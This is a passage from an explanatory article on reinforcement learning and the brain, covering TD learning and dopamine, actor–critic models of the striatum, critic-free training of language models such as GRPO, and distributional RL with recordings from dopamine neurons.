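- When juice arrived unexpectedly, the neurons fired a burst. With a reward of 1 and no prediction, $\delta = 1$.
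- After the monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the burst came at the cue and the juice itself produced no extra firing. The cue raised the monkey's expectations from nothing, whereas the juice only confirmed them.
- When the predicted juice failed to arrive, firing dropped below its resting rate at the time it was due. With no reward and a prediction of 1, $\delta = -1$.

Studies of animal behaviour inspired TD learning, which then helped neuroscientists interpret the brain, so it wasn't quite the independent invention that Zador and colleagues describe. Dopamine can't be the reason TD learning works in machines. But the match between the algorithm and dopamine neurons is more informative than a loose resemblance, because one equation accounts for when the neurons fire faster, stay at their resting rate or pause.

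Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used Kamin's blocking design with rats and a sugary reward. They artificially activated dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats learned more about the cue that would otherwise have been blocked. This result fits the idea that dopamine acts as a prediction error, because the added burst would signal that the reward was better than expected.

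### Why TD learning can diverge

Engineers adopted TD learning widely, and it performed well early on. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon combined it with a neural network and learned to play backgammon at the level of expert humans. TD learning has a more mixed record on reliability.

The best-known problem appears when an agent combines TD learning with two other common techniques, function approximation and off-policy learning. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. In function approximation, a network shares its weights across states. In off-policy learning, the data comes from a different policy from the one the agent is evaluating, such as recordings of another agent or the agent's own experiences before its policy changed.

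TD learning can diverge even in a network with a single weight $w$. Suppose the network gives room X a value of $w$ and room Y a value of $2w$. X leads to Y, and neither room contains a reward, so the correct weight is zero. When the agent updates X, the TD error is $\gamma \cdot 2w - w$, or $0.8w$ with $\gamma = 0.9$. A learning rate of 0.1 then multiplies $w$ by 1.08. The update raises X's value toward its target, but it raises the target by more. After 100 such updates, the weight is about 2,200 times its original size.

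The estimates wouldn't explode if the agent always continued through Y to the exit. The error at Y is $0 - 2w$, and correcting it reduces $w$ by 40%. Together, the two updates multiply $w$ by about 0.65, so it shrinks towards zero. The estimates explode only if the data contain many visits to X and few to Y, which can easily happen with off-policy data.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a larger example, with 50 states arranged in a ring and a reward at one of them. The learner updated only 40 of the states but used one of the other ten as a target. When each update spread broadly to other states and $\gamma$ was 0.99, TD learning diverged, but Monte Carlo learning with the same broad updates didn't. When updates barely spread, TD learning was stable, but the learner predicted zero for every state it hadn't trained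 on.

The same spreading that lets a network generalise can also make its targets diverge. Calculating the targets with an older copy of the network that changes only occasionally partly remedies this, and many TD agents train successfully despite the risk. But some other remedies reduce the spreading, which leaves the agent less able to handle states it hasn't seen.

### Does TD learning harm generalisation?

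Lyle and colleagues argue that TD learning itself pushes networks towards memorising. Their argument starts with which mistakes produce large TD errors. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and every value in a long chain of states is 5 points too high. The error at each step is only −0.05, because neighbouring values are wrong by the same amount. If the values are instead 5 points too high and 5 points too low in alternate states, the errors are 9.95 in size, about 200 times as large. The agent therefore corrects mistakes that vary sharply between neighbouring states long before it corrects mistakes that those states share.

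Their mathematical result makes this exact for a table of values under a fixed policy, with some conditions on the environment. They split the mistakes into patterns across the states. Each pattern has a number $\lambda$, which is 1 when the pattern is the same everywhere and −1 when it flips sign at every step. If $e_0$ is the initial size of the mistake in one pattern, then after training for a time $t$ its size is

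$$e_t = e_0\,\exp\bigl(-(1-\gamma\lambda)\,t\bigr)$$

Monte Carlo learning reduces the error in all patterns at the same rate, whereas TD learning fits the smooth patterns last, although these are the ones a network could most usefully extend to new states. Lyle and colleagues argue that by then, training on jagged targets has already taught the network to treat neighbouring states separately.

To test this in neural networks, they introduced a measure called update rank. They take a sample of the agent's experiences, train the network for one step on each experience in turn, and record how much each step changes its predictions for all the others. The rank is high if each update changes only one prediction, as in a table, and low if every update moves all the predictions together.

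They trained a standard TD agent on several Atari games. In games with frequent rewards, update rank rose substantially within 5 million frames, and the trained networks generalised less between states than networks with random weights. Agents trained without any reward kept a low rank, as the theory predicts. They also used ProcGen, with agents trained on only ten levels of each game, to compare networks that estimate value with networks that choose actions. A network trained only on TD errors had the highest update rank in every game, at least early in training.

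They then tried distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate a finished one. The new network receives the final answers from the start, so it should never have to fit the jagged early targets. On four Atari games, the teacher trained for 50 million frames, while the student received as many updates as an agent would make in 10 million. Students were more likely than their teachers to choose the same action after random noise was added to the screen. The students that copied the teacher's actions were the most consistent, and in three of the four games they played about as well as the teacher. On ProcGen, students did significantly better than their teachers on unseen levels of five games: *bigfish*, *caveflyer*, *chaser*, *climber* and *bossfight*.

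These results are good evidence that ordinary TD training produces agents that are less robust and generalise less well than they could, but weaker evidence that TD errors are the cause. Distillation replaces the TD errors, but it also gives the student a fresh network and fixed targets, and Lyle and colleagues credit the fixed targets with part of the improvement. Update rank also measures a network's behaviour on states from its training, and the benefit of distillation on new levels varied greatly between games. Trained agents often fail on altered versions of games they have mastered, and TD learning is only one possible reason.

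Distillation also requires a teacher. It improved policies that agents had already found with the help of TD learning, so it repairs that method rather than replacing it.

### The dispute over dopamine

If dopamine turned out not to carry a TD error, TD-Gammon would play backgammon just as well. But the argument that evolution and engineers arrived at the same solution would be weaker, and a different account of dopamine might lead to a better algorithm.

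Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals mainly learn by looking backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal checks its memory for cues that came before it more often than chance would explain. For example, suppose a bell rings 100 times a day and food arrives 10 times, always after the bell. Looking forward, the bell predicts food only 10% of the time. Looking back, the bell preceded every meal. The animal can recover the forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

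$$P(\text{food} \mid \text{bell}) = P(\text{bell} \mid \text{food}) \times \frac{P(\text{food})}{P(\text{bell})} = 1 \times \frac{10}{100}$$

In this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause. Jeong and colleagues call the signal the adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR. In simulations, it reproduces blocking, overexpectation and other classic results, so those results can't be used to choose between the theories. The researchers therefore designed eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum where the evidence for reward prediction errors is especially strong. The table shows four of the tests.

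| Test in mice | Standard TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Dopamine or behaviour observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar water arrives at random times | Response to sugar falls slightly with experience | Response rises | Response rose in every mouse |
| Delay between tone and sugar grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to tone falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| A second tone sounds before the first tone's sugar arrives | Dip at the second tone | Smaller but positive response | Smaller but positive response |
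| Researchers suppress dopamine from the second of two cues until the reward | No learning | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

The first result is particularly hard for the standard theory to explain. A prediction error can't be larger than the error for a completely unexpected reward, yet the response grew as the mice became used to the sugar. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they hadn't needed time to find out that they liked it.

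Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every version of TD learning, because they tested only conventional assumptions about what the animal treats as a state. TD learning's predictions depend on those assumptions, and theorists have almost unlimited freedom in choosing them.

The main reply relies on that freedom. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that a cue predicted a reward and then delivered extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. On a simple retrospective account, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the association, because either way the original cue precedes a smaller share of all rewards.

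TD learning can explain the difference if the wait between trials counts as a state with its own value. Suppose the cue has a value of 0.9 and the wait has a value of zero, so the cue produces an increase in value of about 0.9. If unsignaled rewards raise the value of the wait to 0.4, the same cue produces an increase of only 0.5. When another cue signals the extra rewards, TD learning attributes their value to that cue, and the value of the wait hardly changes.

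The laboratory behind ANCCR, led by Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, has since reported further evidence in a preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). Mice learned that either of two tones could be followed by sugar. One group then heard tone A repeatedly without sugar until they stopped responding. When the sugar returned, they relearned within a few trials, so the memory had survived. A second group heard the unrewarded tone A mixed with trials in which tone B was still followed by sugar. These mice relearned as slowly as they had learned the first time, and 40% never relearned.

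The researchers then tested whether TD learning could explain the result if the first group had treated the unrewarded trials as a separate context, which would have protected the old memory. They gave a third group only unrewarded A trials for five days, followed by days with only B trials. A separate context should have protected the memory of A in these mice too, but they were also slow to relearn it. This strongly supports the retrospective account, because rewards appeared to erase the memory days after the mice had stopped responding to tone A. A recurrent neural network that learned its own states from prediction errors also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

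*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, questions how TD learning treats the learning rate. Mice that received a tone and sugar about once a minute needed 94 trials on average to learn the association, while mice that received them about once every ten minutes needed 8.8. Learning took roughly the same total time in both groups, even though the second had about a tenth as many trials. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Standard TD learning can accommodate these results, since a modeller can choose any $\alpha$, but it doesn't explain why the learning rate would be proportional to the time between rewards.

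The retrospective account explains several results that standard TD models don't, but much of its support comes from one laboratory, and the experiment by Qian and colleagues counts against it. It is too early to say that either theory is right.

### More than one teaching signal

Dopamine may also carry several signals at once. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly low or high tones. In the ventral striatum, dopamine broadly matched a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, it followed the mouse's movements and didn't respond to unexpectedly large or small rewards.

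Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal in the tail as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it expected to take that action. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the tones. Stimulating the signal after a tone made the mice gradually more likely to repeat the action that accompanied the stimulation. Stimulation when the mice received the outcome had no such effect.

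A system that only reinforces repetition can't learn which actions are worth repeating. In the researchers' simulation, an agent that used only action prediction errors kept choosing at random. An agent that used both action and reward prediction errors learned faster than one that used only reward prediction errors, because repetition strengthened the choices that reward had already favoured. This strengthening could make a learned skill more stable but an outdated habit harder to abandon.

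Other experiments suggest that dopamine teaches animals about more than reward, so a single TD error for reward is at best part of what it conveys. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), Melissa Sharpe and colleagues activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events followed which cues. The rats learned to associate the cues with the events that followed, but the cues didn't become valuable in themselves, as the standard theory predicts they would. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo and colleagues found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no connection with reward. Individual dopamine neurons also seem to differ in how optimistic the predictions they reflect are.

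Researchers have implemented both ANCCR and the action prediction error as working algorithms, but tested them as models of animal learning. Jeong and colleagues report that ANCCR found the causes of rewards in simulated environments whose timescales differed by a factor of 100. Greenstreet and colleagues ran their agents on a simulation of the tone task the mice had learned. Neither paper compares its algorithm with a well-tuned TD agent on a standard machine-learning benchmark, or tests whether it performs better with noise or on new levels, so the idea that either would make AI more reliable is still a hypothesis.

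## Separating action choice from evaluation

The maze agent in the TD example always walked the same way to the cheese, so it only had to predict. An agent that must also choose its actions can use the TD error to correct its choices as well as its predictions. An actor–critic system has two learned components, a critic that predicts value and an actor that chooses actions, and it uses the critic's error to correct both.

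### One error, two updates

A reward may come many actions after the one that led to it, which makes it hard to work out which action was responsible. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains that a critic predicts the reward still to come, so it can provide feedback immediately after each action. The actor learns to pursue long-term reward by responding only to this feedback.

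Each step of learning runs as follows:

1. In state $s$, the actor chooses action $a$.
2. The agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$.
3. The critic computes the TD error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, and adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(s)$, as in ordinary TD learning.
4. The actor adds $\beta\delta$ to its preference for $a$ in state $s$, and leaves its other preferences alone.

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two learning rates. Suppose the actor in the cheese maze has no preference between the doors, so it chooses at random, and the critic has learned the correct values for that policy, which are 5.05 for the start and 9 for the corridor. The agent goes right and gets no reward, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $0.9 \times 9 - 5.05 = 3.05$. If both learning rates are 0.1, the critic raises the value of the start to 5.355, and the actor raises its preference for going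 right from 0 to 0.305. Under a common rule, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its preference, so the chance of going right next time rises from 50% to about 58%.

If the agent had gone left instead, it would have eaten the crumb and the error would have been $2 - 5.05 = -3.05$. The crumb is a reward, but a smaller one than the critic predicted, so the preference for going left would have fallen to −0.305. That also makes the chance of going right 58%. The two errors average to zero, as they should when the critic is accurate, but the actor learns from either one. As the agent goes right more often, the value of the start rises towards 8.1 and the error from going right shrinks towards zero.

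### Balancing a pole

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes an early system of this kind, built from two simple units that loosely resembled neurons. In simulation, the system had to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole tipped too far or the cart reached the end of its track, which could be long after the push that caused the failure.

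The critic learned to predict failure. Suppose failure counts as −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95. A push moves a badly leaning pole from a state with a value of −0.6 to one with a value of −0.2. The error is $0.95 \times (-0.2) + 0.6 = 0.41$, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the push, even though the system never receives a positive reward.

Like TD learning, the design drew on psychology, and the actor's rule resembles the learning Thorndike observed in his cats. The connection to the basal ganglia came later. Barto remarked in 1995 that researchers had made relatively little effort to relate these architectures to the nervous system.

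### Looking for the actor and critic in the striatum

Barto proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast the TD error to both the actor and the critic. In his network version, a connection in the critic changes if its input was recently active, while a connection in the actor changes only if its input was active and the actor chose the corresponding action. The actor's rule fits the striatum, where dopamine strengthens connections onto neurons that were just active.

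The striatum contains small patches called striosomes, embedded in a larger region called the matrix. In a companion chapter, James Houk, James Adams and Barto proposed that the striosomes act as the critic, partly because striosomes connect to dopamine neurons, and that the matrix acts as the actor. Barto warned against reading the scheme too literally. An animal probably contains many actor–critic systems, and the "action" of one in the basal ganglia might be a signal to the frontal cortex instead of a movement.

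The best-known human evidence comes from a brain-imaging experiment that John O'Doherty and colleagues published in 2004. In one task, people chose between pictures to obtain fruit juice. In the other, a computer made the choices and people only indicated which picture it had chosen. Activity in the ventral (lower) striatum tracked the prediction error in both tasks, as expected of a critic. Activity in the dorsal (upper) striatum tracked it only when people made their own choices, which suggests that this region works as an actor.

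This supports a division of labour, but not the one Houk and colleagues proposed between striosomes and matrix. The ventral and dorsal striatum each contain both tissues, and the striosomes are too small for such a scan to separate from the matrix. The scan also detected where activity correlated with an error, which doesn't establish which tissue computes the values.

A critic must subtract its previous prediction from its current one, so a biological version needs wiring that delivers both to the dopamine neurons with the right signs and timing. Daphna Joel, Yael Niv and Eytan Ruppin had already concluded in 2002 that the circuits proposed for this relied on assumptions that conflicted with the known anatomy. They also suggested that the basal ganglia compress the cortex's many signals into fewer while keeping the information most relevant to reward.

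The mapping of actor and critic onto brain regions remained unsettled long afterwards. Topalidou, Kase and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Dual Competition*, treat the whole loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia as the actor, and the dopamine regions as essential parts of the critic. Researchers have variously placed the actor in the striatal matrix, the dorsal striatum and a loop that includes the cortex. The evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal is much stronger than the evidence for any of these maps.

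### Learning from actions chosen elsewhere

Topalidou and colleagues also used their model to predict that an animal can learn which of two symbols brings reward more often even while the output of its basal ganglia is blocked. During the block, the animal should choose at random because the basal ganglia can't influence its choice, but dopamine should still change the striatum after each outcome. Once the block is removed, the animal's choices should show that it has learned. They report that an experiment with macaques confirmed the prediction.

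If so, the basal ganglia can learn from actions they didn't choose, which is a problem for a standard actor–critic. Suppose the cortex always sends the maze agent right. The critic soon learns that the start is worth 8.1, and the error at the right-hand door falls to zero. The actor then stops learning, even if its own preference for that door is still weak. If the cortex stopped choosing, the actor might well go left.

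Jack Lindsey and Ashok Litwin-Kumar proposed a solution in *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (2022). In their model, dopamine combines the reward prediction error with "action surprise", which is larger when the basal ganglia would have been unlikely to choose the action. A surprising action that turns out well therefore becomes more likely. When one turns out badly, the negative reward prediction error offsets the action surprise, so the basal ganglia don't just copy the rest of the brain. In simulated navigation and reaching tasks, the model could learn when another controller chose every action, but versions without action surprise couldn't.

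This is off-policy learning, one of the three elements of the deadly triad. The proposal also helps explain why dopamine responds to movement as well as reward. However, it combines surprise and reward in one signal, whereas Greenstreet and colleagues found a separate action prediction error.

### Language models without a critic

The actor–critic design spread widely in engineering. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in 2017, and it became a standard way to train game-playing agents and language models. PPO normally uses a critic to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. It also limits how far one update can change the policy. In a typical setting, raising an action's probability by more than 20% in one update does not improve the training objective any further.

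In a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward often comes only at the end, for instance when a program checks the answer to a maths problem. The critic has to predict that reward from a half-finished answer. It is typically another network about as large as the language model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed the critic. Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), keeps PPO's limit on updates but samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

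$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer a score of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score, so a sound first step gets a negative score if a later mistake makes the answer wrong. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

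DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. R1's success shows that a strong system doesn't need a learned critic. GRPO still separates choice from evaluation in a weaker sense, because it compares each answer's reward with the group average instead of a critic's estimate.

Later comparisons were more favourable to critics. *VAPO* (2025), by Yu Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, restored the critic to train a 32-billion-parameter language model, which scored 60 out of 100 on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DAPO, a refined form of GRPO, had scored 50 with the same starting model. When the researchers skipped training the critic before the actor began learning from it, VAPO's score fell to 11, so a poorly trained critic can be much worse than none. VAPO also differs from DAPO in other ways, and the test has only 30 problems,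 so the ten-point gap doesn't reliably measure what the critic adds.

Whether some of these systems have a critic depends on the definition. The lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic* quote a strict one from Sutton and Barto's textbook, under which a critic must update its estimate for one state using its estimates for later states. A learned value used only as a baseline for the final reward doesn't count. Engineers sometimes configure PPO to use its learned value only in this way, so some versions of "PPO with a critic" are closer to GRPO than you might expect from the name.

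*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on standard control tasks. Methods without a critic did worse than PPO except on short tasks such as CartPole, a modern version of the pole-balancing problem. That makes sense, because the final result of a short run is good evidence of how useful each action was. A language model can also attempt one question many times from the same starting point, whereas a robot can rarely return to the same moment to try something else. A learned critic therefore seems to be worth training when tasks are long or hard to repeat. But these comparisons measure scores and training stability, and provide little evidence of how the finished systems cope with new conditions.

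One earlier study, *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus, did test agents in new conditions. Raileanu and Fergus noted that many agents use the same internal layers for the actor and the critic. Two ProcGen levels can call for the same next move but have different values because one is longer. A critic that memorises each level's length can therefore push the shared layers towards details that the actor should ignore. They gave the actor and critic separate networks and made other changes, and the agents did better on unseen levels.

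### Steering towards a vanished target

In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) gave all their agents separate networks for the actor and the critic, and tested whether dividing each network into specialised parts helps.

The experiment used a task that macaques had already learned. A target appears on a virtual plain, 1 to 4 metres away, and disappears after 0.3 seconds. The agent then steers with a joystick and earns a reward if it stops within 65 centimetres of the target's position. There are no landmarks, so the agent must keep track of its own position. It can predict its speed from its last joystick command, and it also receives a noisy observation of its actual speed, but both sources are unreliable.

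In the "holistic" design, a single recurrent network, which has memory, does everything. In the "modular" design, a recurrent network first estimates the agent's position, and a second network without memory turns that estimate into an action or a value. The modular critic receives the chosen action only in its second part, so the first part can't compute the action's value and has to specialise in estimating position.

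The researchers trained each of the four combinations of actor and critic eight times. The designs had similar numbers of parameters. All four learned the task, but agents with modular critics learned faster and varied less between runs.

The researchers then froze the weights and changed the task in two ways. In the first test, the joystick moved the agent 1.5 or 2 times as fast as before. In the second, a one-second push moved the agent off course at up to 2 metres per second and turned it at up to 120 degrees per second. At the new speeds, the fully modular agent made the smallest errors, comparable to the monkeys'. After the pushes, agents with modular critics made errors comparable to the monkeys' and much smaller than those of agents with holistic critics.

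The pushes also disturbed the agents' internal estimates of their position, which the researchers read from the recurrent networks. The correlation between the forward or backward push and the error in this estimate was −0.67 and −0.69 for the two agents with holistic critics, and −0.42 and −0.30 for the two with modular critics. The weaker correlations mean that the pushes misled the agents with modular critics less.

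The likely explanation is that the modular agents learned which source to trust. In training, the noise had a standard deviation of 20% of top speed for the prediction and 10% for the observation. An ideal estimator would give the observation a weight of

$$K = \frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.8$$

and the prediction a weight of 0.2. Suppose the joystick becomes twice as powerful, and a command that used to produce 100 centimetres per second now produces 200. Ignoring noise, the ideal estimator puts the speed at 180. An estimator with the weights reversed puts it at 120, and after one second it is wrong about its position by 80 centimetres, more than the radius of the reward zone. The modular agent behaved much like the ideal estimator, while agents with holistic critics relied too heavily on the prediction.

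Zhang and colleagues checked this by training agents under 16 combinations of noise. The more an agent relied on observation, the better it handled the new speeds and pushes. Of the modular agents, those trained with unreliable observations correctly learned to distrust them and generalised worst. The architecture helped agents learn the structure of the training task, which was useful only because the same habits worked in the new tasks. When the researchers made observations much noisier than predictions, the holistic agent did better.

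They also gave the agents ten times as much training. The holistic agent then learned suitable weights for its two sources, but it still generalised worse. A further comparison used five critics, each combined with three actors:

| Critic | Parts | Parts that receive the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (holistic) | One recurrent network | The only part |
| 2 | Two recurrent networks | Both |
| 3 | Recurrent network, then one without memory | Both |
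| 4 | Two recurrent networks | Second only |
| 5 (modular) | Recurrent network, then one without memory | Second only |

Critic 5 did best. Critic 3 has the same two parts but did no better than critic 1, which is a single network. Dividing the network therefore wasn't enough, and the benefit depended on restricting what each part could compute. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman, 2025) is consistent with this. It found that, in small networks on simple tasks, separating a network's structure didn't generally guarantee that its parts would specialise.

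This is a careful ablation, with comparable network sizes and tests outside the training conditions, so it meets most of the standard for a gain in reliability. One weakness is that the researchers saved versions of each agent throughout training and, for each test, used the one that performed best under that test's conditions. They did this for every design, so the comparison is fair. But an engineer who didn't know what would change after deployment couldn't choose a version this way, and might see worse results.

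The experiment also covers only one family of tasks, with a few numbers as input instead of images. An earlier version, *Inductive biases of neural networks for generalization in spatial navigation*, proposed that generalisation "requires modular architectures like the brain". The published paper claims only that the modular design suits this task, and the evidence doesn't support more than that. The researchers knew which quantities the agent had to compute and how they depended on one another, and they built the modules to match. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a household robot or a language model needs to compute.

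## Predicting the spread of rewards

A critic's estimate of value is an average, so it doesn't show how much rewards vary. Suppose the maze agent finds a room with two boxes. The blue box always pays 5 points, and the red box pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. Both have a value of 5, so an agent that learns only values can't tell them apart. Distributional RL predicts the whole distribution of future reward, not just its average. A distributional agent would predict exactly 5 from the blue box and an even chance of 0 or 10 from the red one.

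The spread of rewards is different from the agent's uncertainty about the average reward. After two tries, the agent's estimate of the red box's average reward is very uncertain. After 10,000 tries, the estimate is almost exact, but the next reward is as unpredictable as before. Distributional RL estimates that remaining unpredictability. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) makes the same distinction. It matters for reliability because a narrow prediction doesn't mean that the agent's surroundings are familiar. In an unfamiliar room that happens to look like one with a blue box, a neural network may give a reward of 5 a probability of 100%.

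Predicting the spread doesn't make an agent cautious either. The standard distributional agents still choose the action with the highest average reward, so they would be indifferent between the two boxes. Engineers can make an agent prefer safer rewards, but that changes what the agent is trying to achieve.

### C51 and quantile regression

Distributional RL applies the TD update to whole distributions instead of single values:

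$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(s',a')$$

Here $Z(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. This total varies from run to run, and the $D$ means the two sides have the same distribution. The agent takes the distribution it predicts for the next state, scales it by $\gamma$ and shifts it by the reward.

A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so each method needs an approximation. C51, the algorithm Bellemare and colleagues introduced, uses 51 fixed, evenly spaced reward totals, and the network assigns a probability to each. Suppose there were only three totals, 0, 5 and 10, and the agent is in a corridor that leads to the red box. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the box is worth 0 or 9 from the corridor. Since 9 isn't one of the totals, C51 splits its probability between the two neighbours and gives more to the nearer one, with 80% going to 10 and 20%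 to 5. The target for the corridor is then 50% for 0, 10% for 5 and 40% for 10, which still averages 4.5. The network treats each total as a category and learns to match these probabilities using cross-entropy, the loss function that image classifiers normally use.

One drawback of C51 is that its designers have to guess the range of possible totals in advance. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, removed this requirement by fixing the probabilities and letting the totals move. Their network makes $N$ predictions, each of which stands for an equal share of the probability. Each prediction has a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and minimises the loss

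$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the target minus the prediction. With $\tau = 0.9$, each target above the prediction pushes it up nine times as hard as a target below pushes it down. The size of the error makes no difference. The prediction therefore settles where 90% of the targets lie below it. In practice, they got the best results from a smoothed version of this loss, in which small errors produce smaller corrections.

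Distributions can be less stable than averages. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent's estimate of the red box's average reward drifts between 4.99 and 5.01 as it learns. At 5.01 the agent will open the red box, so it predicts 0 or 10 for the corridor. At 4.99 it will open the blue box, so it predicts a certain 5. The average for the corridor hardly moves, but the predicted distribution changes completely. Bellemare and colleagues proved that when an agent always chooses the action with the highest estimated value, exact updates bring the averages to their correct values, but the distributions may never settle. If the policy is fixed, the distributions converge too.

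### Optimistic and pessimistic predictors

A third method is closer to ordinary TD learning. It also weights positive errors by $\tau$ and negative errors by $1-\tau$, but larger errors produce larger corrections. A prediction $V$ for the red box stops moving when the average upward and downward corrections are equal:

$$\tau \times \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - V) = (1-\tau) \times \tfrac{1}{2}V$$

The solution is $V = 10\tau$. Every reward from the blue box is 5, so each prediction for it settles at 5 whatever its weights. Statisticians call these predictions expectiles.

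| τ | Blue box (always 5) | Red box (0 or 10), expectile | Red box (0 or 10), quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | Anywhere from 0 to 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The same reward can produce a positive error in one expectile predictor and a negative error in another. If the red box unexpectedly gave a reward of 6, the predictor with $\tau = 0.1$ would have an error of +5, while the one with $\tau = 0.9$ would have an error of −3. Ordinary TD learning would produce a single error of +1. If dopamine neurons work like the set of predictors, some should fire faster after a reward that makes others pause.

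### Dopamine neurons that disagree

Biology didn't inspire these algorithms. Bellemare and colleagues trace the mathematics to research on sequential decisions from the 1970s and 1980s, and cite a 2010 RL method that used predicted distributions to manage risk. The comparison with the brain came three years after C51, in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020). They took their hypothesis from the AI research and tested it on mouse recordings that a Harvard laboratory had already published.

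In one task, six mice received water in one of seven amounts, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. Their dopamine neurons switched from pausing to firing faster at different amounts, some between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest. If every neuron compared the reward with the same average, they would all switch at about the same amount. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 significantly below it.

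Noise could make identical neurons look different, so the researchers randomly split each neuron's trials in half. The switching point in one half predicted that in the other, with a correlation of 0.58. Neurons also differed within a single mouse: after 5 microlitres, 6 of 16 fired above their resting rate and 5 fired below it.

In the other task, five different mice were given smells that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Ten of 31 neurons were significantly optimistic, meaning that their response to the 50% smell was closer to their response to the 90% smell than to the 10% smell. Nine were significantly pessimistic. The researchers would have expected about three neurons to pass either test by chance.

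Variety alone would be weak evidence for distributional RL, since neurons differ in many ways. But the theory also predicts that a neuron is optimistic because it gives more weight to positive errors. Neurons that responded more steeply to rewards above their switching point than below it should therefore switch at larger rewards, and they did. The researchers also used the switching points and slopes of the 40 neurons to reconstruct a distribution with several peaks, much like that of the rewards the mice had received.

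Researchers noticed this match afterwards, but it is better evidence than most such resemblances because the algorithm predicted a specific relationship that standard TD learning doesn't. But the samples were small, and most of the neurons came from separate recording sessions. The study also doesn't explain how the unequal responses arise. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* offers a possible mechanism, in which the way neurons scale their response to reward makes positive and negative errors unequal.

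### Later recordings

Some of the differences between dopamine neurons may be unrelated to predicting a distribution. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) recorded 52 dopamine neurons in mice that heard a tone and then always received a reward. The firing of 16 neurons tracked the reward, that of 17 tracked licking, and that of 20 tracked none of the features the researchers examined. The researchers used each neuron's location and proteins to infer which part of the striatum it probably supplied. Neurons with the same likely target behaved more alike than neurons with different ones.

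In another experiment, they measured the activity of dopamine fibres in four regions of the striatum. If the fibres signal prediction errors, they should barely respond to a fully expected reward. This was true in only two regions, the dorsomedial striatum and the core of the nucleus accumbens. The fibres in the two lateral regions still responded strongly. In a simulation, agents based on the neurons that probably supply the first two regions estimated values more accurately than an agent based on all the neurons.

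As with the blue box, the reward in this experiment never varied, so optimistic and pessimistic predictors should all have settled on the same value and then made no prediction errors. The mice may have been unsure exactly when the reward would arrive, or the lateral regions may simply receive a different kind of signal, as the tail of the striatum seems to.

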